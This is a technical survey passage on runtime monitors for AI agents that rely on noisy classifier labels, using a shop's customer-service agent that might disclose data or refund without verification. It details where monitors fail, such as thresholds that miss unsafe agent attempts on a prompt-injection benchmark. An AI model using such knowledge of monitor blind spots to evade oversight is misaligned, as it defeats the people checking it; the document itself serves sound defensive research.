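|---|---|---|
| None | Alarm | 61% |
| One, at message 3 | No alarm | 1.8% |
| One, at message 19 | No alarm | 8.6% |

The ordinary monitor treats the last two cases alike, but the label in message 19 is weaker evidence than the label in message 3. Under the model, the verification has an 8.1% chance of falling in message 3 and a 1.5% chance of falling in message 19, while a false positive is equally likely in both. If the shop held every refund with more than a 5% probability of a skipped verification, it would ask the second customer to verify again but not the first.

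The model can also represent runs of errors if its hidden state records whether the previous label set was right, as in the Markov model of label errors.

### From missing events to noisy sensors

An early use of HMMs in runtime verification dealt with missing events. Monitoring every event slows a program down, so some monitors sample only part of the run. In 2011, Scott Stoller and colleagues introduced "runtime verification with state estimation", which uses an HMM of the program to fill in the gaps. They extended the forward algorithm to compute the probability that the run satisfies a temporal rule. Later work used the same approach to balance the overhead of monitoring against the remaining uncertainty.

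*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) illustrates such a gap with a Mars rover that should receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is in autonomous mode, 90% of the messages are routine pings, 5% order maximum speed, 3% order a stop and 2% order low speed. If a message does not arrive, the rover can use these percentages to estimate which mode it should now be in. A ping in the next slot would show that it should be in autonomous mode, because mission control sends pings only in that mode.

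For the shop, a gap occurs when the labeler times out, and the filter then carries out only the prediction step. A refusal should instead have its own column in the confusion matrix if the labeler refuses to judge violations more often than harmless text, as one model did in the human rights tests. If the labeler refused to judge 5% of disclosures and 0.1% of harmless messages, a refusal would multiply the odds of a disclosure by 50.

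*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) considers sensors that give wrong readings. In its example, an aircraft is about to land while a vehicle moves near the runway, and a perception module reports the vehicle's position with some error. Suppose the vehicle is equally likely to have stayed on the right or moved to the middle. The module reports "middle" with probability 1/3 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. After a "middle" report, the probability that the vehicle is in the middle is 9/13, or 69%.

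Each state also has a risk *r*(*s*), such as the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps. The risk after a series of readings is the average over the belief:

risk = Σ *b*(*s*) × *r*(*s*)

Nobody can assign probabilities to the choices the vehicle's driver makes. Junges and colleagues therefore use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that contains both random events and choices that have no assigned probabilities, and calculate the highest risk that any pattern of choices could produce. A customer's decisions in a chat also have no assigned probabilities.

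Filtering becomes much harder in such a model because different choices lead to different beliefs, and the monitor must track them all. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2*n* + 1 states that require 2ⁿ beliefs, so 41 states can require more than a million beliefs. Discarding small probabilities isn't safe. In one example, a monitor that drops a state with a 25% probability later rules out a series of observations that is possible.

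Their alternative makes one copy of the model for each observation and sends every path that contradicts the observations back to the start. A model checker then finds the choices that make danger most probable. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of observations, but the memory needed grows with every new observation.

### Checking a monitor before it runs

A monitor doesn't have to calculate probabilities during the run. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) shows how to do the calculation in advance and produce an ordinary automaton that reads the observations and raises alarms. The automaton can run on a small device, and engineers can check it before using it.

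In the paper's introductory example, a car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor can't distinguish the last two. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 10%. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or 59%. If the alarm threshold is 25% and the monitor has to handle at most three readings, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct.

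The general method builds the automaton by trial and correction:

1. A learning algorithm called L* asks whether particular observation sequences should cause an alarm. The HMM provides the answer by calculating the risk of each sequence.
2. L* proposes an automaton that agrees with all the answers so far.
3. The program tests the automaton on a small random sample of sequences, which quickly exposes common mistakes.
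4. If the automaton passes, a verifier searches all sequences up to a fixed length, the horizon, for a missed or false alarm.
5. Any mistake goes back to L*, which revises the automaton. If there is none, the automaton is finished.

In step 4, the verifier combines the automaton with the HMM and treats the next observation as a choice. It then searches for a series of choices that leads to high risk without an alarm. Each choice must be the same for all hidden states, because they share a single observation sequence.

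"No missed alarms" here means that the automaton raises an alarm for every sequence within the horizon whose risk, calculated from the HMM, is above the threshold. This is narrower than what the shop would mean by the phrase. A car can be off the road after "dry, icy" without an alarm, and this doesn't count as a missed alarm because the calculated risk was only 10%. The proof therefore shows that the automaton applies the HMM and the threshold correctly, not that it catches every violation.

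Van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether an automaton is correct in this sense is coNP-complete. A mistake is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can rule out mistakes efficiently in every case. Even approximating the highest risk that the automaton could overlook is hard.

Their program, ToVer, nevertheless produced monitors that are provably correct on as many as 10²² sequences. For a version of the landing example with 128 hidden states, ToVer took about 21 minutes to show that an automaton with 394 states missed no alarms within ten observations. The horizon, meaning the number of observations checked, was a more serious limit. For the icy road, which has only three hidden states, a check for false alarms took at most a second for ten readings but nearly 21 minutes for 25, which is half the number of messages in the shop's conversations.

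The experiments also show why testing alone may not be enough. When up to 100,000 random test sequences replaced verification, 6 of the 38 resulting monitors missed alarms. The verified monitors were two to five times smaller when the automaton could either raise an alarm or stay silent at risks between 10% and 35%.

### Using the labeler's confidence

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 as well as a label. A probabilistic monitor can use the score to distinguish borderline cases from obvious ones, a difference lost in a yes-or-no label.

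Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a drone near a no-fly zone. The drone's most likely position is outside the zone, but the probability that it is inside may be 10% or 40%, depending on how precise the position estimate is. In their logic, ProbSTL, a rule can refer to such probabilities directly, for instance by requiring the probability of being inside the zone to stay below a limit. They check these rules by progression, the same rewriting method that TRAC uses.

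A score is useful in this way only if it is calibrated, which means that events occur in 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8, and likewise for other scores. Calibration also depends on how common the event was in the examples. If half of the examples contained disclosures, a calibrated score of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In the shop's ordinary traffic, this gives a 0.2% probability of a disclosure, not 99%. The general conversion is

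likelihood ratio = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

where *q* is the score and *c* is the share of examples that contained the event. If the shop used *q* itself as the probability of a disclosure, it would carry the base rate of the examples over to its own traffic.

Overconfident scores cause larger errors in the monitor's probability as it combines more of them. Suppose that, in the balanced examples, only 90% of messages with a score of 0.99 really contain a disclosure. The correct likelihood ratio is then 9 instead of 99. With two independent scores of 0.99, the monitor would calculate a 16.4% probability of a disclosure when the correct figure is 0.16%.

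The shop can correct this by measuring how often events occur at each score in a calibration set, but extreme scores require a lot of data. For one score to raise the probability of a disclosure from 1 in 50,000 to 50%, its likelihood ratio must be about 50,000. Even if every disclosure received that score, the shop would need about 150,000 clean messages, none of them with that score, to show with 95% confidence that the ratio is that high.

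### Separating uncertainty from disbelief

A probability of 50% can mean that there is no evidence, or that there is plenty of evidence on both sides. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, keep these cases apart. In their logic, each event has an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the event and *s* against it, the opinion is

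belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. After 50 observations for the event and 50 against it, belief and disbelief are each 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. If the event has a base rate of 50%, its expected probability is 50% in both cases, but the shop would gain much from asking the customer another question only in the first case.

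The user chooses how "always" and "eventually" combine the opinions from successive steps. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence, which suits independent observations. Averaging is better when the observations are dependent. For example, five positive labels with independent errors give a belief of 0.71 under cumulative fusion. If all five come from the same model reading the same sentence, averaging keeps the belief at 0.33, the value for a single label.

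The verdict can depend on this choice. Herd and colleagues simulated an agent whose confidence that it was safe dropped briefly and then recovered. The agent satisfied "always safe" under cumulative fusion, because the other evidence outweighed the drop, but violated it under another method that gives more weight to conflict. Cumulative fusion would therefore be dangerous for Rule A, because 49 harmless messages don't make up for one disclosure.

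The logic suits facts that persist, such as an obstacle in the road, better than events that happen once. It also has no "until", so it can't express Rule B as the shop wrote it. Herd and colleagues tested it only on artificial sequences of opinions, not on the output of a real classifier.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that estimates what will happen next, whereas the filter estimates what has already happened. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs and builds a Markov chain from these counts. During a new run, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

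Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini to carry out household tasks in a simulator. The threshold for the interventions below was 90%:

| Response to a warning | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In simulated driving, ProbGuard's results depended heavily on the threshold. At 30%, it flagged none of the safe runs and warned of every violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance. At 50%, it flagged 75% of the safe runs, and at 70%, it flagged all of them.

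ProbGuard's guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the probability calculated from the learned Markov chain is, with high confidence, close to the one for the true chain. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For driving, a weaker form of the guarantee would need 185 to 1,016 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

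More runs wouldn't help if the list of facts left out something important. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover this case. The same problem arises if a classifier supplies the facts. ProbGuard would then estimate the transitions between labels, and even a precise estimate could describe the conversations poorly. Noisy labels of a Markov chain generally don't form a Markov chain, because earlier labels still carry information about the hidden state.

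### When the model is wrong

If the HMM is right, the filter's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 14% of the cases to which it assigns a 14% probability of a disclosure contain one. The HMM relies on assumptions about how the agent and its customers behave and about how the labeler errs, and a mistake in either set changes the probabilities.

Suppose the shop's monitor assumes one disclosure in 50,000 messages, a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. If one of these figures is wrong, the correct probabilities after independent positive labels on the same message are:

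| What is really true | One label | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 0.18% | 13.9% | 93.6% |
| Disclosures are ten times rarer | 0.018% | 1.6% | 59.3% |
| The false positive rate is 2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 64.6% |
| The miss rate is 30% | 0.14% | 8.9% | 87.3% |

An error in the confusion matrix compounds with every label, whereas an error in the prior affects the odds only once. For example, doubling the false positive rate halves the odds after one positive label and divides them by eight after three.

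Under Rule B, the assumption about the agent may be the more dangerous one. When the labeler reports a single verification at message 3, the monitor calculates a 1.8% probability that the agent skipped verification. This calculation assumes, based on the agent's past behavior, that each message has a 10% chance of being the verification. If a new version of the agent lowers that chance to 1%, the correct probability is 48%, but the monitor would still output 1.8% and approve the refund.

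As a precaution, a monitor can use ranges instead of single numbers for the error rates. The shop's calibration set put the false positive rate between 0.61% and 1.54% and the miss rate between 2.1% and 26.5%. With these ranges, the probability of a disclosure after two independent positive labels is between 4% and 34%. Using the higher figure is more cautious but will cause more alarms.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use simulated runs to learn a range for each transition probability in an HMM. They then calculate the highest risk under any model within those ranges. If the true model is within the ranges, the result is never lower than the risk calculated from the true model.

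In a simulation of two robots, a monitor using an ordinary hidden Markov model, with a single estimate for each probability, underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, though usually by little. A monitor using a range for each probability almost always overestimated it. In another test, designed to include situations that rarely occur, the ordinary monitor sometimes rated high-risk sequences as low-risk because it had learned from very few examples of them. The monitor with ranges needed more computing time, about 20 milliseconds per estimate in one test, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary monitor.

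Ranges don't help if the model lacks a state that matters. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the system's variables from the learning program, the guarantee no longer applied, and in one test the cautious monitor underestimated some risks. For the two largest models, none of the methods produced estimates close to the correct ones. The researchers suspect this was partly because violations were much rarer in those models, as they are in the shop.

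## Monitors that give verdicts only when label errors cannot change them

A probabilistic monitor needs a model of how often the agent misbehaves and how often the labeler errs. Another kind of monitor needs only a statement of which errors are possible, such as "at most three labels in a conversation are false positives". It checks every trace of events that could have produced the labels, given that statement, and gives a verdict only if the verdict is right for all of them. Otherwise it stays undecided. If the statement is correct, the actual trace is always one of these, so the verdicts are sound even when some labels are wrong.

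### Rule A with a limited number of false positives

Suppose at most *k* labels in a conversation are false positives. Then *k* + 1 disclosure labels prove a violation of Rule A, because at least one of them must be correct. With *k* or fewer, all of them could be wrong, so the monitor gives no verdict. If *k* is at least 1, a single disclosure therefore raises an alarm only when *k* false positives accompany it, because it produces only one correct label.

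*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Its logic, EDMon, describes what a monitor can conclude from a trace that may contain errors. If at most *k* steps carry wrong labels, *j* + *k* reports of an event prove that it occurred at least *j* times. No LTL condition can prove this from fewer reports. If the labeler never reports the event, this proves only that it occurred at most *k* times. A monitor that allows for even one missed disclosure can therefore never certify a conversation as free of disclosures.

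The shop has error rates for its labeler, not a limit on the number of errors. With independent errors at the usual rates, different choices of *k* would have these effects in conversations of 50 messages:

| False positives allowed for (*k*) | Labels needed for an alarm | Clean conversations that exceed the limit | Conversations with one disclosure that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39.5% | 93.9% |
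| 1 | 2 | 8.9% | 36% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% |

Like a *k*-of-*n* rule, the method works better for repeated violations. If the labeler's misses are independent, the monitor with *k* = 3 would still catch about 95% of conversations in which the agent discloses the same address in five messages.

### Rule B and the number of errors each state requires

For other rules, the monitor can keep a small table. For each state of the rule's automaton, it records the fewest label errors that must have occurred for the real conversation to be in that state. It deletes any state that requires more errors than the limit allows, and gives a verdict when all the remaining states have the same verdict.

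Suppose at most one verification label is wrong, either a false positive or a miss, and the refund comes from the tool log and is exact. If the labeler reports no verification before a refund at step 20, the table develops as follows:

| After | Undecided | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 0 errors | Impossible | Impossible |
| 19 messages without a verification label | 0 errors | 1 error | Impossible |
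| The refund | Impossible | 1 error | 0 errors |

The monitor can't report a violation, because the customer may have proved their identity in a message that was mislabeled. It can't report *satisfied* after one verification label either, because that label could be wrong. After two such labels, at least one must be correct, so the verdict becomes *satisfied*.

This monitor cannot report the refund at step 20 as a violation, whatever the labels are, because it has no guarantee that the labeler catches every verification. If the shop had that guarantee, 19 messages without a verification label would prove that the refund was a violation, even if the labeler could still produce false positives.

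### Corrupted, lost and reordered labels

Monitors often run on a different machine from the system they check, and the connection can damage the trace. Data from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover, for example, arrive out of order, and some messages arrive days late. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, asked which rules a monitor can still check under such conditions. They use two definitions:

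- A rule is *immune* to a type of error if the monitor's verdict is always the same with and without the error.
- A verdict is *trustworthy* if, whenever the monitor gives it for the damaged trace, it is also the right verdict for the original.

Applied to the shop's rules, these definitions give the following results:

| Possible error | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| A step appears twice | Immune | Immune |
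| Two neighboring steps change places | Immune | No settled verdict is trustworthy |
| A step disappears | *Violated* is trustworthy | No settled verdict is trustworthy |
| A wrong label set replaces the right one | *Violated* is not trustworthy | No settled verdict is trustworthy |

Rule B depends on the order of events, while Rule A does not. Swapping a verification with the refund that follows it makes a compliant conversation look like a violation of Rule B. This can happen even when every label is correct, for instance if several labelers work in parallel and the monitor reads their answers in the order they arrive. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) also points out that reordering alone can change a verdict.

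If steps can disappear, an alarm under Rule A is still correct, because restoring the missing steps can't undo a disclosure. The *undecided* verdict isn't trustworthy, since the disclosure may be in a missing step. The same reasoning applies to a labeler that misses events but never invents any. Kauffman and colleagues call a rule "permissive" if adding steps to a violating trace never repairs it, and *violated* is trustworthy under loss for every such rule. They also stated the converse, but Ferguson and colleagues found a counterexample. A monitor for "eventually *p*" never outputs *violated*, so that verdict can't be wrong, but the rule isn't permissive, because adding a step in which *p* is true can repair a violating trace.

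Corruption, the last row of the table, most closely matches a labeler that makes both kinds of mistake. Almost no rule is immune to it. The rule "every request is eventually acknowledged" is immune, but only because its verdict is undecided for every finite trace. Rule A is not, because one false positive changes its verdict from undecided to violated.

The general proof relies on a result by Kauffman and colleagues that a rule immune to one error is immune to any number of errors of the same type, because the errors can be applied one at a time and none of them changes the verdict. Enough corruptions can turn any trace into any other trace of the same length. A rule immune to corruption must therefore give every trace of a given length the same verdict, so a monitor for it is useless.

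This result doesn't apply to the test with *k* + 1 labels, because that test checks the labels against a stricter condition than Rule A. The condition is chosen so that *k* errors can't produce it in a clean conversation.

Two damaged logs can also be used to prove more than either one alone. Ferguson and colleagues consider one channel that may swap two neighboring steps and another that may corrupt one step. Suppose each channel produces a complete log of the same two steps, and both logs show a verification followed by a refund. The verification must have come first, because the reverse order would require two wrong entries in the second log, and that channel can corrupt only one. The first log alone would not settle the order, since the channel could have swapped the steps.

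Sometimes the monitor can wait for the missing information. In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) developed a three-valued logic for messages that arrive late or not at all. Their prototype processed hundreds of events per second when messages arrived out of order. Waiting helps when a label is late, but not when it is wrong and never corrected.

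### Labelers that answer "unknown"

When a labeler is uncertain, it can output "unknown" instead of guessing. An ordinary monitor can't use this output, because it treats an event missing from the label set as one that didn't happen. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) distinguish the two cases by replacing each event *p* with two events, "*p* is true" and "*p* is false". If neither is in the label set, *p* is unknown.

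Their case study is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. Its monitor sometimes can't distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one type of radiation from another. In their example, the rover finds a cut in the first barrel and gamma radiation at the first two, then abandons the mission. The monitor receives no information about the cut or the type of radiation. If it treated both as absent, it would wrongly report a violation of "never abandon the mission without gamma radiation" and wrongly conclude that the rover had passed an undamaged barrel and moved on to the next.

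To avoid this, Ferrando and Malvone build the monitor from three automata, which check whether the trace so far can still be extended to one that satisfies the rule, one that violates it, or one that leaves it undefined because information is missing. Their combined answers give six possible outcomes. The monitor can report *satisfied*, *violated* or *undecided*, that the rule will stay undefined, that it can still be satisfied but not violated, or that it can still be violated but not satisfied. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever this monitor outputs *satisfied* or *violated*, a monitor with complete information would give the same verdict.

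The proof assumes that the labeler is right whenever it gives a definite answer. Suppose the shop had such a labeler, and each message independently had a 2% chance of being labeled "unknown". About 64% of 50-message conversations would then contain at least one unknown label, so the monitor couldn't certify them as free of disclosures. Under Rule B, the monitor would prove a violation for 68% of unverified refunds at step 20 and leave the other 32% undecided. If the labeler recognized a verification, that would settle the rule no matter how many other labels were unknown.

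### Keeping unknown values as symbols

Marking a value as unknown can discard useful information. If *p* is unknown, the three-valued logic leaves "*p* or not *p*" unknown too, although it is true whether *p* is true or false. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) avoids this by giving each unknown value a name and calculating with it as in algebra.

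In their introductory example, a monitor checks that a computer's load, added up over the last three readings, never exceeds 15. The first reading, *x*, is missing but lies between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7. After the third reading, the total is *x* + 9, or between 10 and 14. The fourth reading adds 7 and removes *x*:

*x* + 9 + 7 − *x* = 16

The load has exceeded the limit, whatever *x* was. A monitor that stored only the range from 10 to 14 would add 7 and subtract something between 1 and 5. It would get a range from 12 to 20 and couldn't reach a verdict.

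Users can also add assumptions about the system, such as a limit on how fast a value can change. After each step, a solver checks which verdicts are consistent with the readings, the rule and the assumptions. The authors call a monitor "perfect" if it draws every conclusion about the current step that follows from this information.

The list of symbols could grow without limit during a long run. For rules that use only true-or-false values, the monitor can instead store which combinations of current values are still possible. There are finitely many of these, so a perfect monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory. The same is true for linear equations, but not for rules that mix the two. For mixed rules, Kallwies and colleagues use an approximation that stays sound but may miss verdicts.

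They tested the method on two kinds of recorded data:

- **Car emissions.** The monitor had to decide whether a test drive was valid. It still reached the right verdict when 20% of the readings were known only to within 7%. Simple ranges worked equally well here. With completely missing readings, neither method could reach a verdict without assumptions. When the researchers added the assumption that values such as speed and altitude change little between readings, the symbolic monitor tolerated up to 4% missing readings.
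- **Heartbeats.** The recording had 2,700 readings and 14 heartbeats. The symbolic monitor found every beat even when 20% of the readings were uncertain by up to 20%. After a burst of missing readings, it recovered, while the method using ranges lost track for good. Assuming that heartbeats are at least 160 readings apart also helped it identify a beat directly after a burst.

In both tests, the monitor's input marked which readings were uncertain. Mislabeled messages are not marked, so the shop would have to treat every label as possibly wrong. It could write the true label of message *i* as "the given label, reversed if *eᵢ* is true", where *eᵢ* is an unknown that is true when the given label is wrong, and assume that at most *k* of these unknowns are true. The solver would then reach the same conclusions as the table of states for Rule B, and the shop could also give it other facts about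 the agent.

### What a model of the system adds

Facts about how the system behaves can help a monitor more than a better labeler would. Bollig gives the example of a system in which exactly one of two events, *r* or an error, eventually occurs. An ordinary monitor for "no error ever occurs" stays undecided after seeing *r*, because an error might follow. A monitor that uses a model of the system can output *satisfied*, since *r* rules out an error.

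The shop could use its tool log this way. If the agent can obtain other customers' data only by looking up their records, a conversation without such a lookup can't contain a disclosure, however it is labeled. Suppose one clean conversation in 20 includes such a lookup, and the labeler errs equally often with or without a lookup. Ignoring disclosure labels in the other 19 would reduce false alarms from 39.5% to about 2% of clean conversations, without missing any more disclosures. But if the assumption is false, for example because a customer's own order history contains a neighbor's address, the monitor would clear a real disclosure.

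A related problem is diagnosis, which means detecting a hidden event from its visible effects. A system is diagnosable if an observer can always work out, sooner or later, that the hidden event has occurred. Bollig compares systems that normally produce the visible signal *p* at every step:

| What the observer sees from a hidden error onward | Diagnosable? |
|---|---|
| *p* twice, then *r* forever | Yes, after two steps |
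| *p* for some unknown length of time, then *r* forever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |
| *p* forever | No |

A model checker can answer this question before anyone builds the monitor, called a diagnoser. A disclosure that the labeler misses is also a hidden event. If it leaves no other trace in the shop's records, no monitor that reads only those records can detect it.

### An error rate is not a limit

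All these guarantees depend on specifying which errors can occur, and an average error rate doesn't do that. A labeler that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages could still flag every message in a particular conversation. If its errors are independent, only 0.16% of clean conversations have more than three false positives. If the errors come in runs that average five messages, about 5% do. A calibration set can show that such conversations are rare but can't rule them out.

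Even rare false alarms can outnumber real ones when violations are rarer still. With *k* = 3 and independent errors, 100,000 of the shop's conversations would trigger about 160 alarms. Each alarm would prove that either the agent disclosed data or the labeler exceeded its error limit, but only about one would come from a real disclosure.

A firm limit must come from how the system works. If staff confirm every disclosure label before it reaches the monitor, and they make no mistakes, the monitor receives no false positives.

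The shop must also decide what to do when the monitor stays undecided. Suppose it uses the Rule B monitor that allows for one wrong verification label, and holds every refund at step 20 until the verdict is *satisfied*. With the usual error rates, 1.5% of unverified refunds would get through, compared with 17.4% under the ordinary monitor. But the shop would hold 85% of refunds to customers who had verified their identity once, compared with 8.3% under the ordinary monitor.

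## Setting alarm thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A shop may accept a small share of false alarms if it knows how large that share can get. It can choose the alarm threshold to keep the share below a target. This requires a set of conversations with trusted labels and a labeler that outputs scores. It doesn't require a limit on the number of label errors or a model of how they arise.

### Scores and thresholds

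Suppose the labeler gives each message a disclosure score between 0 and 1, and the monitor for Rule A raises an alarm when any score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

The obvious method, picking a threshold that flags, say, 1% of harmless messages, would again cause false alarms in 39.5% of clean conversations if errors are independent. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) does the same calculation for monitors of LLM agents and finds that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks.

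Even when scores are well calibrated, an alarm threshold can stop many runs that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to an agent that rarely succeeds. A calibrated score puts the chance of success at 0.5% for 99% of runs and at 50% for the rest. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-scoring group is so much larger.

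### Calibrating on whole conversations

The remedy is to count conversations instead of messages:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, *α*.
2. Collect *n* clean conversations that played no part in tuning the labeler.
3. Run the labeler on each conversation and record only its highest disclosure score.
4. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
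5. In a new conversation, raise an alarm as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

For example, nine clean conversations might have these highest scores:

0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.62, 0.91

With *α* = 20%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.62. A new clean conversation causes a false alarm only if its highest score ranks in the top two among all ten conversations. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/10, or 20%.

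This argument assumes that the ten conversations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the messages within a conversation. If the agent repeated one confusing sentence 30 times in the last conversation and the labeler gave it 0.91 every time, tuning the threshold on messages would count 30 errors, but here the conversation contributes a single score. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, uses the same argument to allow any dependence among one machine's sensor readings.

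The cost is a higher miss rate. To estimate it, suppose the labeler's raw scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless messages and one for disclosures, spaced to match its usual error rates. With independent errors and 50 messages per conversation, stricter limits would have these effects:

| False alarms in clean conversations | False positives per message | Disclosures missed, per message | Conversations with one disclosure and no alarm |
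|---|---|---|---|
| 39.5% | 1% | 10% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 0.21% | 23% | 20.5% |
| 5% | 0.10% | 30% | 28.5% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 47% | 46.8% |

No threshold for this labeler would keep both false alarms and missed violations below 10%. Even with the 5% limit, only about one alarm in 71 would be real at the shop's base rate.

Gao found a more extreme case on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to make an agent follow their instructions. One monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

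For Rule B, the shop takes the threshold from the low end of the sorted list instead of the high end. A false alarm occurs when every verification score before a legitimate refund is below the threshold. The shop records the highest verification score before the refund in each verified conversation. With 99 such conversations and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of these scores. A stricter limit on false alarms lowers the threshold, so the monitor misses more unverified refunds.

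### Conformal risk control

The method above is a form of conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size up to a maximum *B*. The loss might be the share of a conversation's disclosures that the monitor fails to flag. The method chooses the least cautious setting for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (average loss in the calibration set) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

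The second term treats the next conversation as if it had the worst possible loss. If the shop already knew the next conversation's loss at every setting, it could choose the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 conversations at or below *α*. Since any of them was equally likely to be the new one, the new one's expected loss would also be at most *α*. The real method never chooses a less cautious setting than this, so the limit still holds. For yes-or-no losses, the method gives the same threshold as the sorted list.

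Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines polyps in medical images, allowing it to miss 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The proof requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The rule "transfer the customer to a human if and only if the customer asks for one" can break this condition, because a reported request can either cause an alarm or prevent one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for such losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the monitor far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026)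 shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that one more calibration example hardly changes the result.

The shop can limit missed violations in the same way, but it needs conversations that contain violations. With 30 such conversations, the lowest limit it can guarantee is 1/31, or 3.2%. For a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most two of the 30.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used such a threshold to detect events in camera images. For each calibration run, the researchers recorded the score of the hardest image that showed the event. In a simulated driving task, the threshold detected 93% of real events, compared with 83% for a threshold that balanced both types of error. However, only 79% of its detections were correct, compared with 87% for the balanced threshold.

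### Average guarantees and confidence guarantees

These limits hold on average over the calibration sets the shop might have collected, so a particular set can give a worse threshold. With 19 clean conversations and *α* = 10%, the threshold is the second-highest score. The false alarm rate averages 10% over many such sets, but about one set in 12 gives a rate above 20%.

A stricter method keeps the false alarm rate below *α* for all but a fraction *δ* of calibration sets. With 300 clean conversations, *α* = 5% and *δ* = 5%, it sets the threshold at the ninth-highest score, while the average guarantee uses the 15th-highest. It needs at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) clean conversations, which is 59 here and 299 if *α* is 1%. With fewer, the monitor can meet the guarantee only by never raising an alarm. This happened in one of Gao's tests, which had 23 independent calibration cases when even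 an *α* of 10% required 29.

### A test on language model output

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML 2026 conference, tested both kinds of threshold. Their monitor receives a safety score after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. They used three sources of text:

- **Math solutions.** Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral 7B solved problems from a collection called MATH, with 90% and 26% correct answers. A model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step.
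- **Red-team conversations.** People tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot over several turns. Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn.
- **FineHarm.** This collection contains single exchanges. A small model trained on the same collection scored each reply as it grew.

Both thresholds kept false alarms within the chosen limits on all three. The share of unsafe text they caught depended on the scores. It was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-team conversations, for which Llama Guard had no special training. On Mistral's math solutions, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong answers when the limit on false alarms was around 30%. That share fell to about 50% when Mistral's own confidence in its words replaced the trained judge's scores.

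When calibrated to limit missed errors in the math solutions, the monitor also stayed within the limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially for Claude.

### E-values and sequential tests

A single threshold depends only on the worst score. A sequential test instead uses e-values to add up evidence from the whole conversation, and it can do so after every message without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

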